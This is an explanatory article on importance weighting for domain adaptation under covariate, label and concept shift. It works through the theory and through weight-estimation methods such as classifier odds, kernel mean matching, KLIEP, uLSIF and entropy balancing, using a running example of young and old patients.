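# Importance weighting for domain adaptation under covariate and concept shift, with and without deployment labels

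## Training data, deployment data and the weights that connect them

Importance weighting is a statistical method for training or testing a predictive model on data from one population when the model will be used on another. Each training example gets a large weight if examples like it are more common in the second population than in the first, and a small weight if they are rarer. The weighted examples then stand in for a labelled sample from the second population, which is often too slow or costly to collect. The method belongs to domain adaptation, which *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw, 2018) defines as the case where the possible inputs and labels stay the same and only their probabilities differ.

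Such a correction is often needed. In one of Kouw's examples, a hospital installs a new MRI scanner whose images differ from those of other scanners because of its calibration, vendor and acquisition protocol, so software trained on the older images does worse on the new ones. Annotating a new set of images would solve the problem but take radiologists considerable time. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) begin *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* with a spam filter that took a few years to build, during which the spam changed. They call the general problem dataset shift, meaning that the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and use.

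### Loss, risk and two groups of patients

Let x stand for the inputs (a patient's age and test results, say) and y for the label that the model should predict (ill or healthy). The source distribution p_s(x, y) is the one from which the labelled training data come. The deployment distribution p_t(x, y) is the one on which the model will work; the subscript t comes from "target distribution", the name in many papers. A model h turns an input into a prediction h(x), and a loss function ℓ(h(x), y) puts a price on the prediction once the label is known. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss, and every model has one risk for each distribution:

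```
R_s(h) = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) p_s(x, y) dx        (source risk)
R_t(h) = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) p_t(x, y) dx        (deployment risk)
```

Training is a search for a model with a low average loss on the source examples. For any given model h, that average approaches R_s(h) as the number of examples grows. As Kouw points out, the usual guarantees of learning theory bound the distance between a sample average and the risk under the sample's own distribution, so they don't bound R_t(h).

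The two risks can differ even when the model is no worse for any individual patient. Suppose that 80% of source patients are young and 20% are old, while in deployment 40% are young and 60% are old. If a diagnostic model is wrong for 5% of the young and 20% of the old in both places, its source error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, and its deployment error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. The deployment error is higher only because more of the patients are old.

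We can predict the 14% error rate by reweighting the source data. Young patients are half as common in deployment as in the source (40% versus 80%), so each young source patient gets a weight of 0.5. Old patients are three times as common (60% versus 20%), so each gets a weight of 3. With 1,000 source patients, there are 40 errors among the 800 young and 40 among the 200 old. After weighting, these count as 20 and 120 errors, for a total of 140 out of 1,000, or 14%.

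### Why the weighted average equals the deployment risk

The same correction works for any loss and any fixed model. Define the importance weight of an example as its deployment density divided by its source density, w(x, y) = p_t(x, y)/p_s(x, y). Then

```
R_t(h) = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) p_t(x, y) dx
       = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) [p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y)] p_s(x, y) dx
       = Σ_y ∫ w(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y) p_s(x, y) dx
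       = the source average of w(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y)
```

The second line multiplies and divides by p_s(x, y), and the remaining steps only rename terms. The corresponding estimate from n source examples is the weighted risk, (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i, y_i) ℓ(h(x_i), y_i), whose expected value is R_t(h) when the weights are correct. A developer can use this estimate to evaluate a finished model or minimise it during training. Kimura and Hino (2024) call the second use importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*.

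Setting the loss to a constant 1 in the identity shows that the weights must average 1 over the source distribution. In the example they do, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.

Nothing so far has depended on how the two distributions differ. But estimating the numerator, p_t(x, y), directly requires labelled deployment data, and a developer with plenty of that data could train on it without the source data. Weighting becomes practical when some factor of the joint distribution is the same in both, because that factor cancels out of the ratio.

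### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution factorises in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) and p(x, y) = p(x|y) p(y). The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs' distribution p(x) while the relation p(y|x) stays the same. Kouw's illustration is a survey on whether a city is overpopulated, in which the interviewer stands on the main square. Most passers-by live in the crowded centre and say yes; people from the outskirts, who would say no, hardly appear. With the distance of a respondent's home from the centre as x, the sample has the wrong mix of distances, yet people at any given distance answer as they would have done at their own front door. Because p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x), the relation cancels:

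```
w = [p_t(y|x) p_t(x)] / [p_s(y|x) p_s(x)] = p_t(x) / p_s(x)
```

Label shift is a change in the label frequencies p(y) while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, give the example of a disease that is more prevalent at one hospital than at another but causes the same symptoms at both. Here the second factorisation is the useful one, and p(x|y) cancels:

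```
w = [p_t(x|y) p_t(y)] / [p_s(x|y) p_s(y)] = p_t(y) / p_s(y)
```

Concept shift is a change in the relation p(y|x), whether or not p(x) changes too. Kouw describes a model that uses a flu patient's age, general health, socio-economic status and severity of flu to predict "remission" or "complications". The people who assign the labels later start to count more conditions as complications, so some patients now get a different label even if the patients themselves have not changed. The weight keeps both factors, [p_t(y|x)/p_s(y|x)] × [p_t(x)/p_s(x)], and the first cannot be estimated without deployment labels because it requires inputs paired with their labels.

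Label shift is nearly always a concept shift as well, if concept shift means any change in p(y|x). Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both populations, but 10% of source patients are sick and 30% of deployment patients are. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the symptom has a 31% probability of being sick in the source population and 63% in deployment. p(y|x) has therefore changed, even though the disease and its symptoms have not. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) gives the general formula, which multiplies the source probability of each class given x by p_t(y)/p_s(y), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This kind of concept shift is unusually simple because one number per class describes the whole change.

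Weighting these patients by the wrong ratio, p_t(x)/p_s(x), would correct the proportion with the symptom but incorrectly leave the probability of illness among them at 31%. Choosing the right ratio requires knowledge of how the data arise. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tie the choice to the direction of causation. In credit card fraud, a customer's behaviour determines the label, so a stable p(y|x) is plausible. In diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so a stable p(x|y) is more natural. Many real problems are mixed. A medical model, for example, may well use both age, which comes before a disease, and symptoms, which come after it.

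Label shift is also called prior shift, prior probability shift and target shift. In "target shift", as Liu and Guo and also Kimura and Hino use the term, the target is the variable to be predicted, whereas in "target distribution" it is the population where the model will be used. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, describe target shift only as a change in p(y), which does not by itself imply that p(x|y) is stable.

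"Concept shift" is used even less consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found it, or "concept drift", used for every kind of dataset shift. They also quote a definition of covariate shift by Cieslak and Chawla under which p(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that p(y|x) stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed or, where the label causes the inputs, a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. Kouw, Lemberger and Panico, and Jeanselme and colleagues also hold p(x) fixed. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) uses the term for any change in a conditional distribution.

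The narrow definition simplifies the theory, but it leaves out a case that practitioners should expect, in which a new hospital has different patients and also labels them differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that case aside as rarer than the others and, in their view at the time, impossible to solve. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate class frequencies from unlabelled data, also excludes it as "essentially unlearnable". Both verdicts are reasonable if the developer has no deployment labels and doesn't know what form the change takes, but they are too pessimistic otherwise.

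### Overlap

The proof of the identity divides by p_s(x, y), which is valid only where p_s(x, y) > 0. The source must therefore give some probability to every kind of case found in deployment, a requirement called overlap, positivity or support coverage. Under covariate shift, it is enough that p_s(x) > 0 wherever p_t(x) > 0. Under label shift, it is enough that every class seen in deployment also occurs in the source. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for epidemiologists, calls the version for patient characteristics external positivity, which requires every combination of characteristics in the target population to occur in the study as well. The source can also include kinds of patients that never appear in deployment, because their weight is zero.

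If the old patients are removed from the source, overlap fails. The remaining young patients each have weight 0.4/1 = 0.4, so the weighted error is 0.4 × 5% = 2%, while the deployment error is still 14%. The average weight is now 0.4, and the missing 0.6 is the share of deployment patients that the source does not cover. Rescaling the weights to average 1 hides this gap and gives an estimate of 5%, which is no better founded because no weighting of young patients can measure the model's error on old ones.

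Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that where the source has no probability mass, p_s(y|x) can be any function without contradicting the source distribution. If the source contains no old patients, the question of whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed for them therefore has no answer, and a measure of concept shift that averages over them can take arbitrary values. Chen and Xia instead use optimal transport, which matches two distributions with the least total movement of probability mass, to pair source inputs mostly with nearby deployment inputs. Their measure averages the difference in label distributions over these pairs. It is well defined, but the source still has no data on old patients, so how much can be learned about them depends on how similar the nearest source cases are.

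Overlap can also hold formally but be too weak to be useful in practice. If one source patient in a thousand were old, the weight for old patients would be 0.6/0.001 = 600, and in a sample of ordinary size the estimate would depend on a few people. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) reports that much existing work assumes the density ratio is either bounded or, if unbounded, exactly known, which avoids the problem.

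### From survey sampling to machine learning

Importance weighting is older than machine learning. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) studied surveys in which some members of a population are more likely to be sampled than others. Their estimator of a population total multiplies each sampled unit's value by 1/π, where π is the unit's probability of inclusion, and sums the results, so a person with a 1 in 30 chance of being sampled counts as thirty people. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* explains the estimator.

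This gives the same answer as before for the two groups of patients. Suppose the deployment population has 4,000 young and 6,000 old people, and the source is a sample of 800 young and 200 old people drawn from it. The inclusion probabilities are 1/5 and 1/30, so the weights are 5 and 30. Weighting the 40 errors in each group gives 200 and 1,200 errors, a total of 1,400 out of 10,000, or 14%. Physicists and statisticians had reached the same algebra while computing integrals by simulation. Kimura and Hino trace their method, importance sampling, to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. When a distribution is difficult to sample from, importance sampling draws from an easier one and weights each draw by the ratio of the first distribution's density to the second's.

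In causal inference, the gap in the data is that a study records how a treated patient fared, but not how the same patient would have fared without the treatment. Statisticians fill this gap by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability, given the patient's characteristics, of receiving the treatment they actually received. The probability of treatment is called the propensity, so the method is called inverse-propensity weighting. Survey designers know the inclusion probabilities because they set them, but outside randomised trials analysts have to estimate the propensities from the data, which adds a source of error that Horvitz and Thompson did not face.

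Shimodaira (2000) extended importance weighting to prediction in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit with the first definition of covariate shift. The abstract mentions sample surveys as an application, identifies the weighted fit with a method that survey statisticians already used, and derives the weight from the importance sampling identity. The weight is the density of the covariates (the inputs) in the population divided by their density in the observations. Shimodaira showed that this weight is the best choice in large samples when the model is too simple to represent the true relation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) still describes reweighting by this ratio as a common way to handle covariate shift, though one that can be unstable in finite samples.

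The two traditions kept different words because they began from different questions. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists ask how a person came to be in the study, and the natural quantity is a probability of selection. Machine-learning researchers more often begin with two datasets that no selection process connects, such as film reviews and tweets, and the natural quantity is a ratio of densities. Where the source is a selected part of the deployment population, the translation takes one line. Let S = 1 mark selection into the source. Bayes' rule gives p_s(x) = P(S=1|x) p_t(x)/P(S=1), and therefore

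```
p_t(x) / p_s(x) = P(S=1) / P(S=1|x)
```

The density ratio is the inverse selection probability multiplied by the constant P(S=1). In the example, P(S=1) is 1/10, so the weights are (1/10)/(1/5) = 0.5 and (1/10)/(1/30) = 3. Kimura and Hino, who attribute the result to Zadrozny, state that selection must not depend on y given x. This is the covariate shift assumption. If ill old people were more likely to join the study than healthy old people, weighting by age would not correct the selection bias.

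Epidemiologists distinguish this situation from one where the target population lies at least partly outside the population that the study sampled. Webster-Clark and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin among male American doctors. Extending its results to all doctors who were eligible for the trial is a matter of generalisability. Extending them to American men who are not doctors is a matter of transportability, since no such man could have been in the trial. For separate populations the usual tool is inverse-odds weighting. Pool 1,000 source and 1,000 deployment patients: among the old, 200 come from the source and 600 from deployment, so the odds of belonging to the source are 1 to 3 and the inverse is 3. Among the young the odds are 800 to 400, and the inverse is 0.5. (With samples of unequal size the inverse odds need rescaling by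 a constant.)

The two fields also differ in what they transfer between populations. Epidemiologists usually transfer the effect of a treatment, which compares what would happen with and without it, so they need assumptions about treatment assignment as well as about the populations. Domain adaptation deals with a model's predictions or its error. The distinction is not strict, and Jeanselme and colleagues, who work on predicting deaths in intensive care, refer to the transportability of prediction models.

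### What the available data allow

Unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to estimate p_t(x)/p_s(x) under any kind of shift, given overlap, but this ratio equals the full weight only if p(y|x) has not changed.

Estimating p_t(y)/p_s(y) from unlabelled inputs requires the label shift assumption. Liu and Guo show that p_t(x)/p_s(x) is then the average of p_t(y)/p_s(y) over the source distribution of labels given x. In the symptom example, 38% of deployment patients have the symptom. If it still occurs in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, the prevalence must be 30%. The inputs must also distinguish the classes, because prevalence could not be inferred if the symptom were equally common in both groups. A few labelled deployment cases make this inference unnecessary but give noisy estimates.

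| Data from deployment | p_t(x)/p_s(x) | p_t(y)/p_s(y) | p_t(x, y)/p_s(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No samples | Only from outside knowledge of the inputs, such as a published age distribution. Correct weight under covariate shift. | Only from outside knowledge of the label frequencies, such as a known prevalence. Correct weight under label shift. | Not estimable, unless covariate or label shift reduces it to a ratio known from outside. |
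| Unlabelled samples | Estimable, given overlap in the inputs. Correct weight under covariate shift. | Estimable under label shift, if every deployment class occurs in the source and the inputs distinguish the classes. | Not estimable in general. Under covariate or label shift it equals the corresponding simpler ratio. |
| A few labelled samples | Estimable but noisy; added unlabelled samples help. Correct weight under covariate shift. | Estimable by counting labels, if the labelled cases are a random sample of deployment. Correct weight under label shift. | Estimable in principle under any shift, given overlap in inputs and labels together and a random labelled sample. With few labels it also takes an assumption about the form of the change. |

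## Estimating weights from unlabelled deployment inputs

If x only records which of two age groups a patient belongs to, a developer can estimate the covariate shift weight w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x) by dividing the fraction of the n_t deployment inputs in each group by the fraction of the n_s source inputs in that group. Counting fails when x contains dozens of measurements, because hardly any two patients share the same values. Several methods avoid this problem.

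### Why dividing two density estimates works badly

The obvious approach is to estimate p_t(x) and p_s(x) separately and divide the first by the second. Kernel density estimation, for example, places a small bump on every sample point and estimates the density at x as the average height of the bumps there. This can work well for one or two inputs. But dividing each of ten measurements into ten ranges gives ten billion combinations, so nearly every patient is the only one with their combination, and the estimate depends mostly on how wide the analyst makes the bumps. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) conclude in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that the approach tends to perform poorly, particularly in high dimensions.

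Dividing one density estimate by the other can magnify their errors. Huang, Smola and colleagues point out in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* that small errors in the source density can lead to large weights. Suppose the true densities at some x are 0.02 in deployment and 0.01 in the source, so the weight should be 2. Underestimating the deployment density by 0.008 gives a weight of 1.2, while underestimating the source density by the same amount gives a weight of 10.

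The ratio can also be much simpler than either density. If two hospitals differ only in the ages of their patients, and patients of the same age have the same distribution of other measurements at both, the ratio depends on age alone, however complicated that distribution is. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 (source) and 1 (deployment), the ratio is exp(x − 1/2), whose logarithm is linear in x. Estimating the ratio directly therefore makes sense.

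### Classifying inputs by origin

The most widely applicable direct method turns the problem into classification. It is the inverse-odds weighting of the epidemiologists, with any probabilistic classifier in place of their usual logistic regression:

1. Pool the source and deployment inputs, leaving out the labels y.
2. Mark each input with its origin, source or deployment.
3. Train a probabilistic classifier to predict the origin from x.
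4. Give each source example the weight w(x) = (n_s/n_t) × P(deployment|x)/P(source|x).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A share n_t/(n_s + n_t) of the pool comes from deployment and a share n_s/(n_s + n_t) from the source, so

```
P(deployment|x) = n_t p_t(x) / [n_t p_t(x) + n_s p_s(x)]
P(source|x)     = n_s p_s(x) / [n_t p_t(x) + n_s p_s(x)]

P(deployment|x) / P(source|x) = (n_t/n_s) × p_t(x)/p_s(x)
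```

Multiplying the odds that a patient comes from deployment rather than source by n_s/n_t gives the density ratio. Suppose there are 1,000 source patients (800 young, 200 old) and 500 deployment patients (200 young, 300 old), so n_s/n_t = 2. Of the 500 old patients in the pool, 300 come from deployment, so P(deployment|old) = 0.6 and the weight is 2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3. Of the 1,000 young patients, 200 come from deployment, so P(deployment|young) = 0.2 and the weight is 2 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.5. Without the factor n_s/n_t, both weights would be half their correct values, and the estimated deployment error would be 7% instead of 14%.

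The method computes weights from the classifier's probabilities, so the classifier must be calibrated as well as good at ranking inputs, meaning that about 80% of the inputs to which it gives an 80% probability of coming from deployment should do so. Overconfidence can greatly inflate the weights because odds rise steeply near 1. With samples of equal size, probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give weights of 9, 19 and 99. *KMM-CP* (2026), which presents a method for making prediction sets under covariate shift, lists sensitivity to calibration as a weakness of classifier weights, along with high variance where overlap is limited. A developer can often improve calibration by fitting an increasing curve that maps the classifier's scores to the observed frequencies on held-out inputs.

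For the weights to be right, the classifier must be calibrated and also capture the differences between the populations. A classifier that gives every patient in the example a probability of 1/3, the deployment share of the pool, is perfectly calibrated, but all its weights are 1.

A flexible classifier causes another problem if it is used to compute weights for its own training examples. A decision tree that splits until every leaf contains examples from only one origin gives each of its source examples a deployment probability of 0, and so a weight of 0. Cross-fitting prevents this by computing each source example's weight with a classifier that was not trained on it. The developer divides the pool into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four, uses it to compute weights for the source examples in the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been held out once. Each part should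 contain source and deployment examples in the same proportion, so that n_s/n_t stays the same.

The choice of training loss also matters, because it affects where a classifier with limited data or flexibility will be inaccurate. Zellinger (2024) explains in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* that the usual losses do not prioritise accuracy where the ratio is large. The logistic loss puts an emphasis of 1/(c(1 + c)) on errors around a ratio of c. That is 1.33 at the young patients' ratio of 0.5 and 0.083 at the old patients' ratio of 3, or sixteen times less. Large weights have the most influence on an importance-weighted result, so Zellinger derives losses that emphasise large ratios instead. In a simulated regression, one of them reduced the squared deployment error from more than 0.067 to less than 0.040. However, these losses give flatter estimates of the ratio when data are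 few.

The two datasets must also record the inputs in the same way, since a classifier will use any difference it finds. Webster-Clark and colleagues faced this problem when they weighted the participants of a breast cancer trial to resemble patients in a later national registry. The status of HER2, a protein that guides treatment, was unknown for 53% of the trial patients but only 10% of the registry patients, because testing was less common in the early 2000s. A classifier could therefore have used "unknown" to tell the two groups apart, even though it says little about the tumour. To avoid this, the researchers merged "unknown" with "negative" in both datasets.

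### Kernel mean matching

Huang and colleagues choose the weights so that weighted source averages match deployment averages. Very different populations can have the same average age, so their method, kernel mean matching, matches the averages of a large family of functions at once. It does this with a kernel k(x, x′), a similarity score for two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, falls from 1 towards 0 as the inputs move apart. With kernels of this type, unlimited data and overlap, only the true density ratio makes all the averages match.

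With finite samples, the weights β_i are the solution of a quadratic programme:

```
minimise     ½ Σ_i Σ_j β_i β_j k(x_i, x_j) − Σ_i κ_i β_i
where        κ_i = (n_s/n_t) Σ_j k(x_i, x′_j)       (x′_j: deployment inputs)
subject to   0 ≤ β_i ≤ B   and   |(1/n_s) Σ_i β_i − 1| ≤ ε
```

κ_i is large for a source case that is close to many deployment cases, which draws weight to it. The first term discourages weight on source cases that already have many similar source cases around them. For the two groups of patients, let the kernel be 1 for patients of the same group and 0 otherwise. Then κ is 2 × 200 = 400 for the young and 2 × 300 = 600 for the old. The best total weights are also 400 and 600, which spread over 800 young and 200 old source patients give 0.5 and 3.

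The analyst has to set B (the largest weight allowed), ε and the kernel width. Huang and colleagues recommend an ε of the order of B/√n_s, because even the true weights do not average exactly 1 in a finite sample. The width is harder to choose because the programme produces weights only for the source cases, not a function that the analyst could score on held-out inputs. Huang and colleagues used the same width as in their predictive model.

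They tested the method on standard datasets, deliberately biasing the selection of training examples. It improved on unweighted training in all 23 experiments and was the most accurate method in 13, sometimes beating weights computed from the true selection probabilities. Estimated weights can beat true ones because they also correct for chance variation in the sample. If a source sample happens to contain 220 old patients instead of the expected 200, the true weights make old patients 63% of the weighted sample, while estimated weights restore the correct 60%. The method even helped in experiments where selection depended on the label, which violates the covariate shift assumption. This is probably because selecting by label is nearly the same as selecting by input when the inputs almost determine the label.

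Their theory shows that, even with the correct weights, the gap between the matched averages is of the order of √(B²/n_s + 1/n_t), where B is now the largest true ratio. The bound does not depend on the dimension of x, but if the largest ratio is ten times as large, keeping the same bound requires a hundred times as many source cases. The bound also covers only the averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimated weights are close to the true ones.

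### KLIEP and least-squares fitting

Other methods estimate the ratio as a function r(x), which the analyst can evaluate at new points and therefore tune by cross-validation. The usual form is a weighted sum of Gaussian functions, r(x) = Σ_l α_l φ_l(x), with coefficients α_l to be estimated.

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) of Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues starts from the fact that r(x) p_s(x) should equal the deployment density. It minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between p_t(x) and r(x) p_s(x). This divergence is a constant minus the deployment average of log r(x), so the problem becomes

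```
maximise     (1/n_t) Σ_j log r(x′_j)
subject to   (1/n_s) Σ_i r(x_i) = 1   and   α_l ≥ 0
```

Without the first constraint, doubling r would always improve the objective. For the two groups, KLIEP maximises 0.4 log r(young) + 0.6 log r(old) subject to 0.8 r(young) + 0.2 r(old) = 1, which again gives r(young) = 0.5 and r(old) = 3. To choose the width of the bumps, the analyst holds out some deployment inputs and picks the width with the highest average log r(x) on them. KLIEP remains in use, for example in *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026). *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) treats KLIEP as a natural baseline for a method that replaces the fixed bumps with a neural network and adds constraints on further moments.

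Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, fit r(x) to the true ratio by least squares. This looks impossible, since the true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square removes the difficulty:

```
½ E_s[(r(x) − w(x))²] = ½ E_s[r(x)²] − E_s[r(x) w(x)] + constant
                      = ½ E_s[r(x)²] − E_t[r(x)] + constant
```

The second line uses the identity behind importance weighting, that a source average with weights w is a deployment average. Both remaining terms are averages that we can estimate from the two samples. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions. Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) requires non-negative coefficients and adds a penalty λ Σ_l α_l. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, uses the penalty (λ/2) Σ_l α_l² and has the closed-form solution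 α = (H + λI)⁻¹h. Here H holds the source averages of the products φ_l(x) φ_m(x), h holds the deployment averages of φ_l(x), and I is the identity matrix. uLSIF then sets any negative coefficients to zero.

In the two-group example, with one indicator function per group, H has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and h is (0.4, 0.6). With λ = 0, the weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for young patients and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for old patients. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and 0.6/0.3 = 2. The penalty shrinks the old patients' weight far more because the source has few old patients. A larger λ gives more stable weights but corrects less of the shift. Kanamori and colleagues show that the leave-one-out cross-validation score also has a formula, so trying many values of λ and the width takes little compute.

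*Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2011) puts these methods in one framework, where each minimises a different measure of distance between the estimated and true ratios. With enough data and a flexible enough model, they converge on the same answer, so the choice between them mostly affects where the errors fall in small samples.

### When only deployment averages are available

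Sometimes no individual deployment inputs are available. For example, a hospital abroad may be unable to share patient records but willing to report that 60% of its patients are old and 30% have diabetes. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation as common and recommends weighting methods such as entropy balancing. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed this guidance.

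Entropy balancing looks for the most even weights that reproduce the reported averages. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, write it as follows, with p_i the share of the total weight that source case i receives, Φ(x) the list of reported quantities and m their deployment averages:

```
minimise     Σ_i n_s p_i log(n_s p_i)
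subject to   p_i > 0,   Σ_i p_i = 1,   Σ_i p_i Φ(x_i) = m
solution     p_i proportional to exp(λ·Φ(x_i))
```

The importance weight is n_s p_i, and λ contains one number for each reported average. If the only reported average is that 60% of deployment patients are old, each old patient's weight is six times each young patient's, and the weights are again 3 for old patients and 0.5 for young ones. There is no solution if no weighting of the source patients can reproduce the reported averages, for instance because the reported mean age is higher than the oldest source patient's age.

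The form of the solution shows that the method assumes the logarithm of the true ratio is a linear function of the reported quantities. Sheng and colleagues show that the estimated mean of an outcome is correct in large samples even if this assumption fails, provided that the expected outcome is linear in those quantities. When estimating a model's deployment risk, the outcome is the model's loss, so this second condition requires the expected loss given x to be linear in the reported quantities.

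Both can fail when the populations differ in how characteristics combine. Two hospitals may have the same shares of old patients and of diabetic patients, yet most of the diabetics may be old in only one of them, a difference that can't be seen in the separate averages. In simulations by Sheng and colleagues where the shift involved such an interaction, entropy balancing was biased, and the bias did not fall as the samples grew. Their alternative lets the analyst specify another formula for the ratio, which can include interactions, and fits it to the reported averages. It removed most of the bias when the formula was correct. With K reported averages, however, the formula can have at most K + 1 parameters. Sheng and colleagues also provide a test of the formula, but it works only with fewer than K + 1 parameters, because fitting K + 1 leaves no spare information to test. The test therefore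 can't be used on the formula behind entropy balancing, which has exactly K + 1.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Deployment data needed | Cost | With many inputs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two density estimates | Individual inputs | Low to moderate | Poor beyond a few inputs | Huge weights where the source density is too low |
| Classifier | Individual inputs | One classifier, or several with cross-fitting | Often workable with regularisation | Overconfident probabilities |
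| Kernel mean matching | Individual inputs | Quadratic programme with an n_s × n_s matrix | Depends on distances between inputs | Badly chosen kernel width |
| KLIEP | Individual inputs | Iterative optimisation for each width | Depends on distances between inputs | Very large weights on the few source cases near a deployment cluster |
| LSIF and uLSIF | Individual inputs | Low for uLSIF: one linear system per setting | Depends on distances between inputs | Too little penalty gives unstable weights, too much shrinks the large ones |
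| Entropy balancing | Averages only | Low: one parameter per average | Only as good as the reported averages | Missed interactions, or no solution |

When individual deployment inputs are available, the classifier is usually the best starting point. It handles mixed data types and large samples, whereas the matrix in kernel mean matching takes about 80 gigabytes for 100,000 source cases. Gaussian kernels also become less useful as input variables are added, because the distances between cases become more alike. Methods that use these kernels are better suited to a modest number of numerical variables, and uLSIF takes the least computation to tune among them.

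*Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a method that needs no tuning. It assigns each deployment case's share of the weight to the nearest source case. With 1,000 source and 500 deployment cases, a source case that is the nearest neighbour of three deployment cases gets a weight of 1,000 × 3/500 = 6. At least half of the source cases in this example get no weight, which matters more for training a model than for estimating an average. In high dimensions, the nearest source case may also be far away.

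Lu and colleagues emphasise that, with any estimation method, errors in the weights carry over into the model trained with them. For images and text, developers often compute the weights from a network's learned features instead of the raw inputs.

### Ratios with no upper limit

Even simple examples can break the usual assumption of a bounded ratio. The ratio exp(x − 1/2) of the two normal distributions grows forever as x increases. Kernel methods have particular trouble here because, in the usual setting, the functions they can represent are all bounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* solves this in three steps. The first is to compare deployment with a mixture of the two populations instead of with the source alone. If a share a of the mixture comes from deployment, the new ratio is

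```
φ(x) = p_t(x) / [a p_t(x) + (1 − a) p_s(x)] = w(x) / [a w(x) + 1 − a]
```

which can never exceed 1/a. The second step cuts off estimates of φ that come too close to this limit, and the third converts them back with w = (1 − a)φ/(1 − aφ).

The cut-off is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors. With a = 1/2, a weight of 3 corresponds to φ = 1.5 and a weight of 600 to φ = 1.9967. Underestimating φ by 0.003 lowers the first weight only to 2.98 but the second to about 315.

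The theory also gives a convergence rate. Let s ≥ 1/2 measure how smooth φ is, and suppose the source average of w(x)^m is finite for some m > 2. The error bound then scales like n^(−r), where n is the number of unlabelled inputs from each population and r = [s/(2s + 1)] × (1 − 4/m). The bound shrinks with n only if m > 4, so very large weights must be quite rare. This condition fails, for example, when both distributions are normal with the same mean but the deployment variance is twice the source variance, because even the source average of w(x)² is then infinite.

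If the averages are finite for every m, regression with the estimated weights can be almost as accurate as regression with the true ones, provided there are enough unlabelled inputs. It is enough for their number to grow like the number of labelled examples to the power 1 + 1/(2s). For s = 1/2 this power is 2, so if there are ten times as many labelled examples, a hundred times as many unlabelled inputs is enough. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect, but a small hospital may not have enough of them.

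Classifiers do not have this ceiling because their odds can be arbitrarily large. But the existing theory for them typically assumes that the ratio has a specific parametric form.

### Checking the weights

Correct weights should make the source inputs look like the deployment inputs. The simplest check compares each input's weighted mean in the source data with its mean in deployment, usually as a standardised difference, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation. Many analysts treat values above 0.1 as a sign of imbalance.

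In the breast cancer example, Webster-Clark and colleagues first used a logistic regression without interactions. It left differences above 0.1, particularly for age, so they added interactions between age and the other variables. The final weights gave these results:

| Characteristic | Trial | Weighted trial | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 25.6% | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| Hormone receptor negative | 32.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
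| HER2 positive | 7.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| No positive lymph nodes | 90.5% | 77.8% | 82.6% |

Age and receptor status now agree closely, but the share of patients without positive lymph nodes has overshot, leaving a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations, still slightly above the threshold. Webster-Clark and colleagues attribute such results to large differences in age and other characteristics, which limited how well the weights could balance everything else.

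Distributions with the same means can still differ, so variances, products of inputs and important subgroups are worth comparing as well. These checks matter most for entropy balancing, which matches the reported averages by construction, so comparing those averages only confirms that the software worked.

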